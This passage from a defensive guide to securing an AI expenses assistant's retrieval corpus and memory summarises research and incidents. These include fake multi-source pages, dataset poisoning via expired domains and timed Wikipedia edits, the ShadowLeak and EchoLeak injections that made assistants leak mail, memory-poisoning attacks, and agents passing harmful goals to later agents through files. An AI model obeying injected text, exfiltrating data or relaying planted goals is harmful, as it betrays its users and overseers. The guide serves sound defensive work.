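The case in the second row needs another test before anyone accuses the hotel, because prices can also depend on the visitor's country or change within minutes. The archive's crawler is an automated visitor too, so a site can refuse it or send it an altered page.

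If the assistant saves the claim in its own notes, it should save the address and the snapshot's hash as well.

### Ten copies of one claim

Checking a single page can't show that the Aurora is quiet, so the natural next step is to look for other pages that agree. How much evidence these pages add depends on whether their writers found out for themselves.

Suppose that before reading anything, the assistant considers the Aurora as likely to be quiet as not, which means odds of 1 to 1. A reviewer who has stayed there would call it quiet with a probability of 80% if it is quiet and 20% if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each source multiplies the odds by

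P(source makes the claim, if it is true) / P(source makes the claim, if it is false)

where both probabilities take into account what the assistant has already read. For the first reviewer, this ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A second reviewer with separate experience multiplies the odds by 4 again. But a website that automatically copies the first review will contain the claim whether it is true or false. Its ratio is 1/1, so the odds don't change.

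| What the assistant finds | Odds that the hotel is quiet | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One review | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One review and nine copies of it | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three independent reviews | 64 to 1 | 98% |

A republisher can add evidence by checking what it reprints. If a newspaper phones former guests before reprinting reviews, keeps all the true ones and drops half of the false ones, its ratio is 1/0.5 = 2. This doubles the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. A marketing firm that would call the hotel quiet whether or not it was has a ratio of 1, so even ten of its pages leave the odds unchanged.

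Agents don't reliably make this distinction. Chen, Ren and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash one, two or three fake pages that looked like separate sources, such as an institution, a news site and a forum. The attack succeeded in 39% of cases with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same page or changing its position in the search results made almost no difference. The model gave a claim extra weight when the claim seemed to come from another source.

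*Is Deep Research Reliable?* found that additional misleading documents had limited influence after the first. The two results may differ because the tasks were different. An agent probably needs to see some apparent support for an unfamiliar brand before recommending it, while an agent writing a research report can adopt a conclusion from one convincing document. An independence check would therefore help most with recommendations and do little against a single persuasive page.

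Pages that cite one another can be even more misleading. In the attack that worked best on average, Chen, Ren and colleagues combined an official-looking page with a review that cited it and a forum post that cited both. It succeeded in 37.2% of cases across the 13 models, compared with 14.2% for an official-looking page alone. Software that followed the citations would have traced the review and the forum post back to the official-looking page.

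When pages don't cite their sources, a monitor can look for other signs of a common origin. Copies often share an unusual phrase, a mistake or an oddly precise number. The sites may have the same owner, or may all have published the claim within hours of one another. Comparing wording alone will miss some of these connections. Google's spam policy describes sites that copy a text and replace words with synonyms, and owners who set up multiple sites to hide how much they publish. Twenty newspapers that honestly print the same news agency report also count as one source.

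Once the monitor has grouped the pages by origin, each group should get one vote in voting defences such as RobustRAG. Otherwise, ten passages from one press release could outvote two passages from separate origins.

The grouping also has to account for whether each page supports the claim. Germain's BBC article repeated the hot-dog story to expose it, so counting the article as a second source would treat a correction as support.

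Asking a second agent does not replace checking a second source. STORM and Co-STORM search in different ways, but the same 37 public pages kept recurring in the results of both. Two agents might both recommend the Aurora because they retrieved the same thread.

A monitor can find evidence that two sources are connected, but it can rarely prove that they aren't. The assistant could suggest asking an employee who has stayed at the Aurora, since hotel marketers would find it hard to influence such a person. The company's expense claims show which employees have stayed there.

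## How can shared datasets be checked?

An operator can load a collection that someone else has assembled instead of searching the live web for every question. The company might give the expenses assistant a copy of Wikipedia for questions about cities, a public set of visa rules and a ready-made index of travel guides. Coding agents often get software documentation this way. A loaded copy stays the same until the operator replaces it, which leaves time to check it, but the operator also takes on the assembler's mistakes. For example, Wikimedia Enterprise publishes pre-parsed English and French Wikipedia articles, which saves the operator work, but any parsing errors are already in the text the operator receives.

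### Links that change hands

Some datasets contain only a list of web addresses, from which each user downloads the content. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider could cheaply change what those users receive. When a site owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can register it and put new content at the old addresses.

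The researchers examined ten datasets of linked images. For $60 a year, an attacker could lease enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in each, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. Older datasets were generally more exposed. In one from 2010, 6.5% of the images were on expired domains, compared with 0.7% in LAION-400M, from 2021. But even a new dataset can be out of date. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

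To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues leased six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

### Snapshots at a predictable time

Wikipedia's volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever was on a page when it was copied. When Carlini and colleagues studied these snapshots, software copied the English Wikipedia twice a month, in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so they could predict to within about half an hour when it would reach most articles. About a third of reversions took more than an hour, so a well-timed false edit would often end up in the snapshot.

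"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expect that limits on suspicious accounts would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

The study was about training data, but a retrieval corpus built from links or snapshots has the same weaknesses, and an attacker needs fewer bad documents. In the tests by Zou and colleagues, five planted texts per question were enough in a corpus of millions, and 0.01% of a million linked pages is 100 pages. The attacker also controls more of what the system reads, because the new owner of a linked web page can rewrite all of its text. In most of the image datasets, only the images could change because the captions were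 stored in the list. The damage to a retrieval corpus is easier to repair, though, because the operator can replace a document without retraining the model.

### What the maintainers changed

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six datasets published a SHA-256 hash of each image so downloaders can reject any image that has changed. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. Three datasets released after the first version of their paper still had no hashes.

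Hash checks also reject files with harmless changes, such as resized images. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the surviving images. Web pages with changing advertisements might fail even more often, so an operator should load stored text instead of fetching pages from links where possible.

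If only links are available, domain registration dates can help. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes a tool that checks how recently the domains a website links to were registered. The operator could flag any domain in a dataset that was registered after the dataset was published. If the page's text has also changed, a person should review the page before the agent reads it.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles into each snapshot in random order over 24 hours. Volunteers took an average of 2.5 hours to detect vandalism, so a false edit made at a random moment would miss the snapshot in about 90% of cases (1 − 2.5/24). They also suggested holding each snapshot for a day and applying any corrections by trusted moderators before releasing it. They estimated that waiting a day would catch 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% after five minutes.

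Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, has since changed its exports, apparently for other reasons. It stopped the mid-month snapshots in January 2026 and introduced a new export system, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page in its task tracker. The new system builds its files from a stored table of page histories, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. Neither page mentions the attack or a random order. In January, Wikimedia also had no plan to retire the old export of current articles, which is a natural choice for a retrieval corpus.

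An operator can create a waiting period without Wikimedia's help by loading each snapshot a week late and leaving out any edits that volunteers have reverted in the meantime. Wikipedia's public edit history shows which edits were reverted.

### Missing and wrong records

People who share a dataset often don't record where it came from or what others may do with it. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning and legal researchers, audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections and compared the licences it found with those listed on three hosting sites (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, *The Data Provenance Initiative*, 2023).

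| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence listed | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Listing too permissive | 29% | 27% | 16% |
| Listed for commercial use, but the licence forbids it | 3% | 7% | 0.4% |

The second row includes datasets with no listed licence that turned out to have a restrictive one. The last row, calculated from the audit's counts, shows that far fewer datasets were explicitly listed as allowing uses that their licences forbade. Contributors had often mistaken the licence on a project's code for the licence on its data. The auditors searched papers and project pages, which reduced the share of datasets without a known licence to about 30%.

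The original sources were even harder to find. Developers combine datasets, rename them and share them again, and often lose track of the sources. Volunteers had to look through about 500 academic papers to find where the text came from. *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) argues that checking a dataset's legal status therefore requires tracing its whole history of redistribution. A licence can determine whether the operator may keep the old copies it needs for comparison, though it doesn't show whether the text is accurate.

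The initiative later extended its audits to nearly 4,000 datasets, including speech and video. Its more recent paper, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), examines downloads of AI models from Hugging Face. Models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. This decline concerns models rather than document collections, but it affects retrieval too, because without the training data an operator can't easily tell whether a model had already learned what a document states.

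### What dataset records contain

A dataset card describes a dataset for human readers, usually covering its purpose, contents, collection and known problems. Croissant, a format introduced by Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues in *Croissant* (2024), puts much of this information in a form that software can read. Search engines can find datasets described in Croissant because it builds on Schema.org, a vocabulary they use. According to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), common machine-learning tools can load these datasets directly.

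A Croissant record has four parts: general information such as the creators and licence, a list of files, the structure of the records, and details for machine learning, such as which examples are for testing. *Croissant Baker* (2026) describes a tool that generates these records from the files themselves. The tool includes information about responsible use only if the user supplies it, because a program cannot work out from a file how the data was collected.

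A software bill of materials lists a program's components with their versions and often their hashes. A similar list for a document collection would name every dataset inside it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) recommends recording hashes or signatures at several points between the source and the user, which would help an auditor find where a text changed. A committee at the standards body OASIS, with members from Microsoft and Red Hat, is developing a cross-industry standard for data provenance.

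| Field | What software can verify |
|---|---|
| Files, sizes and hashes | All of it, by recalculating them |
| Number and structure of records | All of it, by loading the data |
| Creator | Who signed the record, if anyone did |
| Source address | Whether the page still exists and contains the text |
| Licence | Whether it matches the licence at the original source |
| Filtering | Whether the same steps on the raw data give the same result |
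| Collection method and purpose | Very little |

A complete record can look more reliable than it is, so an operator should mark which fields it has verified and which it has copied from the publisher.

Ready-made indexes and documentation libraries need extra checks. The safest way to use a ready-made index, as with signed knowledge packs, is to take only the text and compute new embeddings. For coding agents, Xu and colleagues list attacks that use poisoned documentation, code examples or dependencies (other software that a program needs). An agent that follows a false page might install a malicious package. Software can compare the package names in the documentation with an approved list and run the code examples in an isolated environment. It should also check that the documentation matches the installed version of the software, because instructions that were correct last year may now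 be wrong.

### When the corpus fills with generated text

Suppose the assistant writes a guide to Lisbon from three travel sites, and an employee saves it in the shared folder. Next month the search returns the guide, and the assistant cites it as a source. It may then use the guide to write a second guide, to Portugal. The corpus appears to contain more and more evidence, although all of it comes from the same three sites.

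Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, measured how generated text can displace its sources. For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten web pages. A model then combined random selections of these pages into new articles designed to rank well in search engines. The researchers added the articles one by one, until each question had ten original pages and twenty generated articles. These are the results with BM25:

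| Generated share of all documents | Generated share of the top ten | Generated share of citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 33% | 43% | 56% | 69% |
| 50% | 68% | 77% | 69% |
| 67% | 81% | 87% | 68% |

When a language model ranked the documents instead, generated articles made up 80% of the top ten by the end, and accuracy was 70%. An operator who tracked only accuracy would have seen no problem. Accuracy stayed level partly because the generated articles contained the right answer more often than the original pages did (67% versus 52%). The model that wrote the articles had instructions to use distinctive keywords from the original pages, so ordinary summaries might not rank as highly.

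When Yu and colleagues instead added deliberately false articles, these appeared in search results much less often. The false articles made up 19% of BM25's top ten at the end and almost none of the language model's, and answers hardly ever cited them. The loss of original sources was the larger effect in this experiment.

Some embedding models also favour generated text. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports that training on MS MARCO consistently produced this preference, while training on another set of questions shifted models towards human writing. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) suggests that the preference arises because the passages marked as relevant in training data differ from the others in fluency and wording, much as generated text differs from human text. An operator can test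 its embedding model by having it rank human-written passages against generated versions of them.

Generated text can also make answers less varied. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026), who work at a marketing company, repeatedly turned a model's answers into articles and gave them back to the model as sources. In 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%), the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. Sometimes a single generated article was enough to start this, because models cited their own articles more than other sources. Without such articles, the answers stayed as varied as before. The simulations added no new human writing, so a real collection would probably change more slowly.

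### Labelling each document's origin

The results of the runs without self-written articles are a reason to keep an agent's own writing out of its search results. Software can do this if every document has an origin label. The label on the Lisbon guide would name the assistant as the author and list the three travel pages with their versions. When the search finds the guide, software can use the label to give the model those pages instead.

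In Yu and colleagues' largest collection, about eight of the top ten results were generated. Software that excluded every document labelled as generated would have returned ten original pages. Allowing two generated documents would have left eight places for originals, but Druck and Smith's results suggest that even one generated document can have a large effect. Neither study tested labels, so we don't yet know how well they would work in practice.

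*Large-Scale Qualitative Research with AI* (2026) describes a research archive that uses this approach. Its staff store every transcript, translation and tag separately from the original recording, with a record that traces each one back to it. They can therefore replace an old machine translation without losing the recorded speech.

Labels work best for text from the operator's own agents, because the program that writes the text can also add the label. Documents from outside often have no label, so the accurate value is "unknown", but their web addresses are still useful. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied tools that website owners use to generate junk pages that trap or poison AI crawlers. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used to build many datasets, had stored 511 copies of pages from one of these tools, containing 495 different texts. Some tools write a new text for every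 request, so a list of known hashes can't identify their pages. The study instead traced the pages through the archive's crawl records. An operator who keeps each document's address can remove everything from such a site at once.

### Loading one dataset

Suppose the company wants to replace October's copy of the English Wikipedia with November's. The operator first pins the version by recording exactly which file it loads, instead of asking for "the latest". Otherwise two copies of the assistant could search different texts under the same name. The record should also include the versions of the parser and the embedding model. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends noting the source, collection method, licence, filtering and resulting version of each component of the training data, and the same list suits a retrieval corpus.

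*Dumps*, the guide to the independent download tool wikipedia-cli, shows that Wikimedia lists a SHA-1 hash for each file. A match confirms that the download is complete, but someone could still have replaced both the file and its hash. SHA-1 is also outdated because researchers have created two different files with the same hash. The operator should therefore also calculate a SHA-256 hash and, if possible, compare it with the hash of a copy from another source.

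Software then compares the new version with the old one, article by article. Suppose it finds 400,000 changed articles, 15,000 new ones and 3,000 missing ones. Nobody can read them all, but software can discard edits that volunteers have since reverted and flag changed numbers, new links and changes to articles that the assistant often retrieves. The totals can also reveal processing errors. If 3,000 articles usually disappear in a month and 300,000 disappear this time, the parser has probably failed.

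People should read a sample from each source, because a random sample of the whole dataset can miss a small but risky group. For Wikipedia, the operator could group articles by the kind of account that last changed them. Suppose new accounts made the latest change to 10,000 of 7 million articles. A random sample of 300 from all of Wikipedia would probably include none of those 10,000. If the operator reads 60 random articles from that group and finds no faults, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the group's articles have faults that a reader would recognise, because 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.046. The group could still contain almost 500 planted articles.

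Finally, the operator builds the new index next to the old one and runs the same questions on both. Someone checks the answers that differ before the assistant switches to the new index. The operator keeps October's files, index and settings so that it can switch back within minutes if a problem appears. Before switching back, it has to repeat any deletions made since October, or the old copy will restore text that someone had asked the company to remove. It also has to find the notes and summaries that the assistant wrote from the November version, which is possible only if their labels include the dataset's version.

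## How can user uploads and the agent's own notes be checked?

An operator can inspect a dataset before the expenses assistant searches it, but uploads and the assistant's own notes are added while people are working, so there is no time to inspect them first. For example, an employee may upload a hotel invoice, and within five minutes the assistant may have filed the claim and saved a note about the hotel.

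### What can go wrong with an upload

A file can contain text that a parser extracts but a person never sees. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a demonstrated attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research when it is connected to a Gmail account. Hidden instructions in an email could make the agent collect sensitive messages and send their contents to an outside address. The request left from the provider's servers, so monitoring on the user's computer might have recorded nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. There is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

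Visible instructions can also work if they look like ordinary business text. Aim Security showed this in January 2025 with EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other office programs. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the attack needed only one email from an outsider and no clicks from the employee who received it. The email passed a filter meant to catch injected instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents, and its answer leaked some of their contents outside the company.

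Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. It fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before it became public, and said it knew of no use of the flaw against customers. Reddy and Gujral add that Copilot now strips some links and images from outside messages, and that customers can reportedly stop Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts. But each fix blocks only one route of attack. The United Nations University (UNU) reports that the security company Varonis found three more major Copilot flaws in 2026.

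Bad files can also come from colleagues. *ConfusedPilot* (2024), a study by University of Texas researchers, considered an employee who adds a misleading document to the company's files. Copilot then uses it to answer other employees, who trust the answer because it comes from the company's assistant. The effect could last after the document is deleted. This problem is harder to patch than EchoLeak because employees are supposed to add documents and the assistant is supposed to read them.

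A genuine document can still reach someone who isn't allowed to read it. Suppose the software that builds the index can open every file, including a salary list from the personnel department. An employee who asks about the team's travel budget might then get a colleague's salary in the answer. IT Pro's *Microsoft Copilot could have serious vulnerabilities after researchers reveal data leak issues* reports that the Texas researchers could also make Copilot break confidentiality rules, but a badly built index can expose confidential information without any attacker.

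### Checking a new file

To find hidden text, software can turn each page into an image, as a person would see it, and read the words with character recognition. It then compares them with the words the parser extracted. Suppose the parser extracts 420 words from a hotel invoice and character recognition finds only 396 of them. If the 24 missing words are scattered, the recognition software has probably misread them. If 20 of them form a continuous passage, someone should look at the file.

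Harmless files also contain text that doesn't show on the page, such as speaker notes, comments and image descriptions for blind readers. The invisible Content Credentials for plain text would also trigger an alarm. An operator can run the comparison on a few hundred old uploads to estimate how many false alarms to expect. The operator could also give the model only the visible text, but the model would then miss the speaker notes.

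The comparison can't detect a false statement in visible text, or an email like EchoLeak's that reads like normal correspondence. It would also miss the crossed-out hotel limit from an old handbook, because the number 200 appears in both versions. Software would have to compare the formatting as well as the words to catch that.

A new file should stay in quarantine, outside the shared index, until it has passed its checks. The employee who uploaded it can still use it in their own conversation, so reviewers only need to check files that employees want to share. If employees upload 300 files a day but want to share only 20, a reviewer who spends three minutes on each needs one hour a day instead of 15 hours. A file that looks like a company policy should also need approval from the department responsible. A general reviewer might accept the forged page with the 400-euro limit, but the finance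 department would know that it had never set that limit.

### Who may read what

Each employee's private uploads should stay separate from everyone else's. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes MemLeak, a study in which a search over pooled records returned one simulated user's records to another. Any one of three changes blocked the leak: dividing the store by user, filtering the search by owner, or checking the owner of every result before the model read it. An operator can combine two of them in case one fails.

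For shared files, the software has to check permission at every search. Lin and colleagues write the requirement as

R(q, u) ⊆ { m : u ∈ scope(m) }

Here R(q, u) is the set of records that the search returns when user u asks question q, and scope(m) is the set of people who may currently read record m. Current permissions matter because, if the index uses permissions copied on the day it processed the salary list, an employee who left the personnel department last week can still retrieve the list.

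The filter should also run before the search picks its top results. If software picks the ten best chunks and then removes eight that the employee isn't allowed to read, only two remain, even if the employee is allowed to read the chunks ranked eleventh to eighteenth. Telling the model to keep the forbidden chunks secret is not enough. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) argues that ordinary software should enforce such boundaries because prompt instructions are not a reliable barrier.

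Summaries need their own access check. If the assistant summarises three files and an employee is allowed to open only two of them, the summary can reveal the contents of the third. A cautious rule is to show the summary only to people who are allowed to read all three.

Even perfect permission checks would not have stopped EchoLeak, since the employee had every right to read both the email and the internal documents. The harm came from letting an outsider's text influence what the assistant did with them. The operator therefore also has to limit what an unreviewed file can set in motion. For the expenses assistant, the limits could look like this:

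| Action | Based on an approved policy page | Based on an unreviewed upload |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the uploader's questions | Yes | Yes |
| Answer colleagues' questions | Yes | No |
| Enter an amount in a claim | Yes | Only after the employee confirms it |
| Decide what the spending limit is | Yes | No |
| Save a note that colleagues' assistants can read | Yes | No |
| Send a message or open an outside web address | Only if the employee asks for it | No |

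### How a claim becomes a trusted note

Suppose the Aurora's confirmation email to an employee states that the company has agreed to pay up to 190 euros a night there. The assistant saves a note: "Aurora: up to 190 euros agreed." A month later, another task requires a hotel in Lisbon, and the search returns the note. The email is no longer in the prompt, so the hotel's claim looks like the assistant's own knowledge about its company.

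An agent's saved notes can also state a claim more confidently than the user did. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which this sometimes happened. A user made a claim in one session, and researchers tested the agent in a new one. When the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

Switching off the memory feature doesn't always prevent this. In another experiment in the survey, researchers gave agents harmful goals. Some agents that had no memory to write to passed the goals to later agents through shared files. A monitor should therefore treat any file that an agent writes and later reads as part of its memory.

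### Attacks in tests and in real use

AgentPoison showed in 2024 that an attacker who can write to a store needs to poison very few records. According to Lin and colleagues, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned. In MINJA, from 2025, the attacker had no write access and only asked the agent questions, which led the agent to write the harmful records itself. If an agent serves many people from one memory, any of them could therefore plant harmful records in it.

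The success rates of later attacks depend on what the researchers counted. InjecMEM, which needs a single interaction with the agent, succeeded 76.6% of the time when the search returned the planted record, but only 35.6% of the time overall. This implies that the search returned the record in about 46% of cases (0.356/0.766). Antipov (2026) reports in *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам*, on the Russian site SecurityLab, that in a test of the MEMGHOST attack, even a model trained to ignore outside instructions saved false data from an email 49% of the time. That figure covers only saving the data, and an agent may save a false note without ever acting on it.

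Companies already try to influence assistants' memories for advertising. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to do this. Many were attached to buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled message that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All the senders were real businesses, including some in health and finance.

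Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many succeeded, and success rates varied between assistants and over time. The finding is still solid evidence that people outside laboratories are trying this. These attempts are also a problem for any system that trusts the user's messages, because the text arrives in the user's message box although the user did not write it. Software should label such text as coming from a link.

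### Errors without an attacker

An agent's memory can also go wrong when nobody interferes with it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied a store that an agent fills with its own answers. They started with ten records about one number for an invented company, and in the main test nine of them contained the same wrong number. At each step, software picked eight records at random, the model answered a question about the number, and its answer went into the store as a new record. This continued for 150 steps, with no records removed.

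The store usually ended up either mostly right or mostly wrong. Of 220 runs with five models, 173 finished with mostly false records, 39 with no more than 31% false, and eight in between. Each answer changed what the model was likely to read next. In two runs with the same model and equally bad starting stores, the model saw seven false records out of eight at the first step. In one run it answered correctly anyway and went on to write the truth 148 times out of 150, while in the other it repeated the false number and did so 146 times.

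Larger models did not solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a mostly false store in all 20 of its runs.

Chen and colleagues then added 15 correct records at different times. Each result below comes from 15 runs:

| When the correct records arrived | Runs that ended mostly false |
|---|---|
| At the start | 20% |
| Spread evenly | 33% |
| At the end | 40% |
| Never | 47% |

The percentages are rough, since the rate without any correct records rose to 79% in the larger set of 220 runs. But the order of the three schedules stayed the same when the researchers repeated them with 220 runs each. Arithmetic partly explains why adding correct records early works better. Adding 15 correct records to a store of ten, nine of them false, lowers the false share from 90% to 9/25, or 36%. If the agent has already added 135 false records, the same 15 lower the share only from 99% to 144/160, or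 90%. With 45 correct records, the early schedule reduced the share of bad runs to 7%, while the late one left it at 47%.

A consistency check that let in a new record only if it agreed with the majority helped or did no harm when most of the starting records were true. When nine of ten were false, the check made matters worse by keeping out corrections, and every model's store ended up 99.3% false. Marking where records came from changed the results only if the mark was linked to whether the record was true.

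The results depend on picking records at random. When a search ranked records by similarity instead, the share of bad runs fell from 53% to 3% with one false record among the ten starting records, but rose from about 90% to 100% with nine false records. The search kept returning the same records, so the outcome followed the starting majority. Many real memory systems also overwrite old records, which this store could not do.

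The test resembles the case of a hotel limit fairly well because the models could not have learned the invented number in training, just as the assistant could not have learned the limit. In another test, with real capital cities, models that saw only false records repeated the error 71% of the time for the capitals they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best.

### Deciding what enters memory

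These experiments suggest checking notes early and against something outside the memory. Before the assistant saves "Aurora: up to 190 euros agreed", software can look up the limit in the current handbook. The assistant's other notes are a less reliable check, though an easier one, because they may all come from the same email.

Microsoft 365 Copilot filters out suspected instructions before it saves a memory, and checks whether saving it fits what the user wanted. Microsoft gives no detection rates for either check. Such filters look for suspicious content, so they can miss false facts, as content filters for documents can. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which plain false statements got past the screening. Giving less weight to notes from untrusted sources restored some accuracy, but could also shut out correct information from them.

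A person can approve notes before the agent uses them, as in a system called VerificAgent. For the expenses assistant, the employee could confirm personal preferences, such as an aisle seat, while the finance department approves any note about spending. Most observations don't need to become notes. For example, the assistant can look up the hotel limit in the handbook each time instead of saving a figure that may soon be out of date.

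Every note that does enter memory needs a label with its origin. The one about the Aurora could look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Note | The Aurora states that the company has agreed to pay up to 190 euros a night |
| Who made the claim | The hotel, by email |
| Where the original is | Message number and hash |
| Written by | Expenses assistant, during a booking on 4 May |
| Confirmed by | Nobody |
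| Permitted use | Suggesting a hotel |
| Not permitted | Approving a claim |

Naming the hotel in the note's text also helps, because the model then receives the source of the claim even if the application passes on only that text.

### What a note may authorise

A label protects nobody if the assistant can ignore it. Information-flow control makes ordinary software enforce it. Each piece of text gets a trust level, and anything made from several pieces takes the lowest level among them:

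trust(result) = min( trust(source₁), trust(source₂), … )

Suppose the handbook has level 3, the employee's own request level 2 and the hotel's email level 1. A summary of all three has level 1, the lowest of the three, however official it sounds. If approving a claim requires level 3, the summary can't justify the approval, and the assistant has to go back to the handbook.

CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, apply this idea to agents. According to Lin and colleagues, both systems separate the data an agent handles from the decisions about what it does, and restrict how far untrusted text can influence its use of tools. In the expenses example, the employee's request to file a hotel claim determines the steps: read the invoice, compare the amount with the limit, check the receipt and submit the form. The invoice can supply the amount, but text in it can't remove the receipt check or add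 a step that emails the file to someone.

This protects against injected commands much better than against false facts. An invoice is supposed to supply a price, so this protection doesn't block an inflated one. The assistant still has to compare the price with the booking or ask the employee.

The labels must also be kept at every step. In 2026 Louck described three ways an untrusted claim can gain authority: the agent summarises it, a trusted tool repeats it, or several records appear to confirm it independently. Under Louck's rule, a record can authorise an action only on the basis of its verified origin or someone's explicit endorsement. A web page would therefore not become trustworthy just because a search tool the company trusts returned it. MemLineage, another system, signs each record's history and checks it before sensitive actions, but its guarantee fails if the software fails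 to detect that a note came from a particular page.

Such rules also stop some legitimate work. An employee may ask the assistant to pay a new hotel using the account number on its invoice. The number comes from an untrusted document, so a strict system refuses or asks for confirmation. PerMIT, a system from 2026, asks the user to confirm the exact value for one tool, so approving this account number does not approve the rest of the invoice. But an employee who has to confirm twenty values a day may stop reading them.

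An operator can measure this cost by giving the assistant the same legitimate tasks with and without the rules and counting how many it completes. Lin and colleagues add a useful minimum. Let U be the agent's score with the protected memory, U₀ its score with no memory at all, and u_min the lowest score the operator will accept. Then the test is

U ≥ u_min > U₀

If the protected memory fails this test, the operator might as well switch it off. A memory that rejects every note also blocks all attacks, so counting only blocked attacks would not reveal the failure.

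### What summarising costs when a source must go

When the assistant merges twenty messages into one summary, the label "conversation of 4 May" is too vague to help much. If one of the messages turns out to be false, nobody can tell which sentences in the summary relied on it. The safe response is to discard the whole summary, and the more text a summary covers, the more information is lost.

Lin and colleagues describe a system called LinEra, which records everything the model could see when it wrote a note as a source of that note. Deleting a source then makes every note based on it unreadable. In a test on ten long conversations, researchers deleted 1% of the messages:

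| How the model wrote its notes | Notes lost | Question-answering score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a whole session at once | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 |
| From four messages at a time | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 |

Notes based on a few messages scored higher to begin with and lost far less after a deletion. The scores were measured before the system rewrote any notes from the remaining messages, so rewriting may recover some of the loss. Long summaries may still be useful for reading, but an operator can build them from short notes that record their own sources, and rebuild the summaries when a source is removed.

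The same applies to procedures an agent has learned. In a study of agents that turn past tasks into reusable skills, deleting the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance, because the agents had built later skills from them. Deleting the later skills too recovered more of the performance, but not all of it.

### Permanent history and the right to delete

An auditor investigating a bad note wants a history that nobody can alter. But the person named in the note may want it deleted, and EU law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. A log that links its entries by hashes is designed to reveal deletions. If an administrator removes an entry about an employee's medical appointment, the remaining hashes no longer match, just as if someone had tampered with the log.

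As a compromise, the operator can log only the note's hash, as with a confidential handbook, and later delete the note without breaking the log. But short notes are easy to guess. If the note says "Employee 48213 has a medical exemption", anyone with the log can hash that sentence with each of the 100,000 possible five-digit numbers and find the match in less than a second. To prevent this, software can add a long random value to each note before hashing it and delete that value together with the note. Encrypting the note and later destroying the key, as with deleted embeddings, works in a similar way.

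After that, the log can still prove that a record existed at a certain time and that someone deleted it, but not what the record said. If the assistant approved a 190-euro room because of the medical exemption, an auditor can see that it relied on a deleted note but can't judge whether the approval was correct. No cryptographic method can avoid this, since the auditor needs the information that the employee wants erased.

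The operator therefore has to decide beforehand which details an audit will need and for how long. For the 190-euro room, the log could state that an authorised person had approved an exception, without giving the medical reason. That could stay in a separate file that few people can open, until the period for disputing the claim has passed. The log entry may still be personal data if it contains the employee's name, so it should use a random reference number instead, and the operator should be able to delete the list that links numbers to names.

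Backups raise the same conflict because they can contain records that were deleted later. If the operator discovers poisoned notes and restores last month's memory, it has to repeat all deletions made since then, as it does when it switches back to an old dataset. The list of deleted records it needs for this can consist of random reference numbers. Lin and colleagues also require the restored memory to follow current access rights.

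## What should be logged, and how is a bad answer traced to its source?

Suppose that on 12 May the expenses assistant approved a hotel in Lisbon at 200 euros a night, although the limit had been 150 since 1 April. The finance department notices the error on 20 June. The index has changed several times since the approval, so asking the assistant again may produce a different answer. The department can find the cause only if the software saved enough information on 12 May.

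### Reconstructing one approval

The log for the approval could look like this, with invented details:

| Log entry | On 12 May | Question it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Request | File a claim for a Lisbon hotel at 200 euros a night | What did the employee ask for? |
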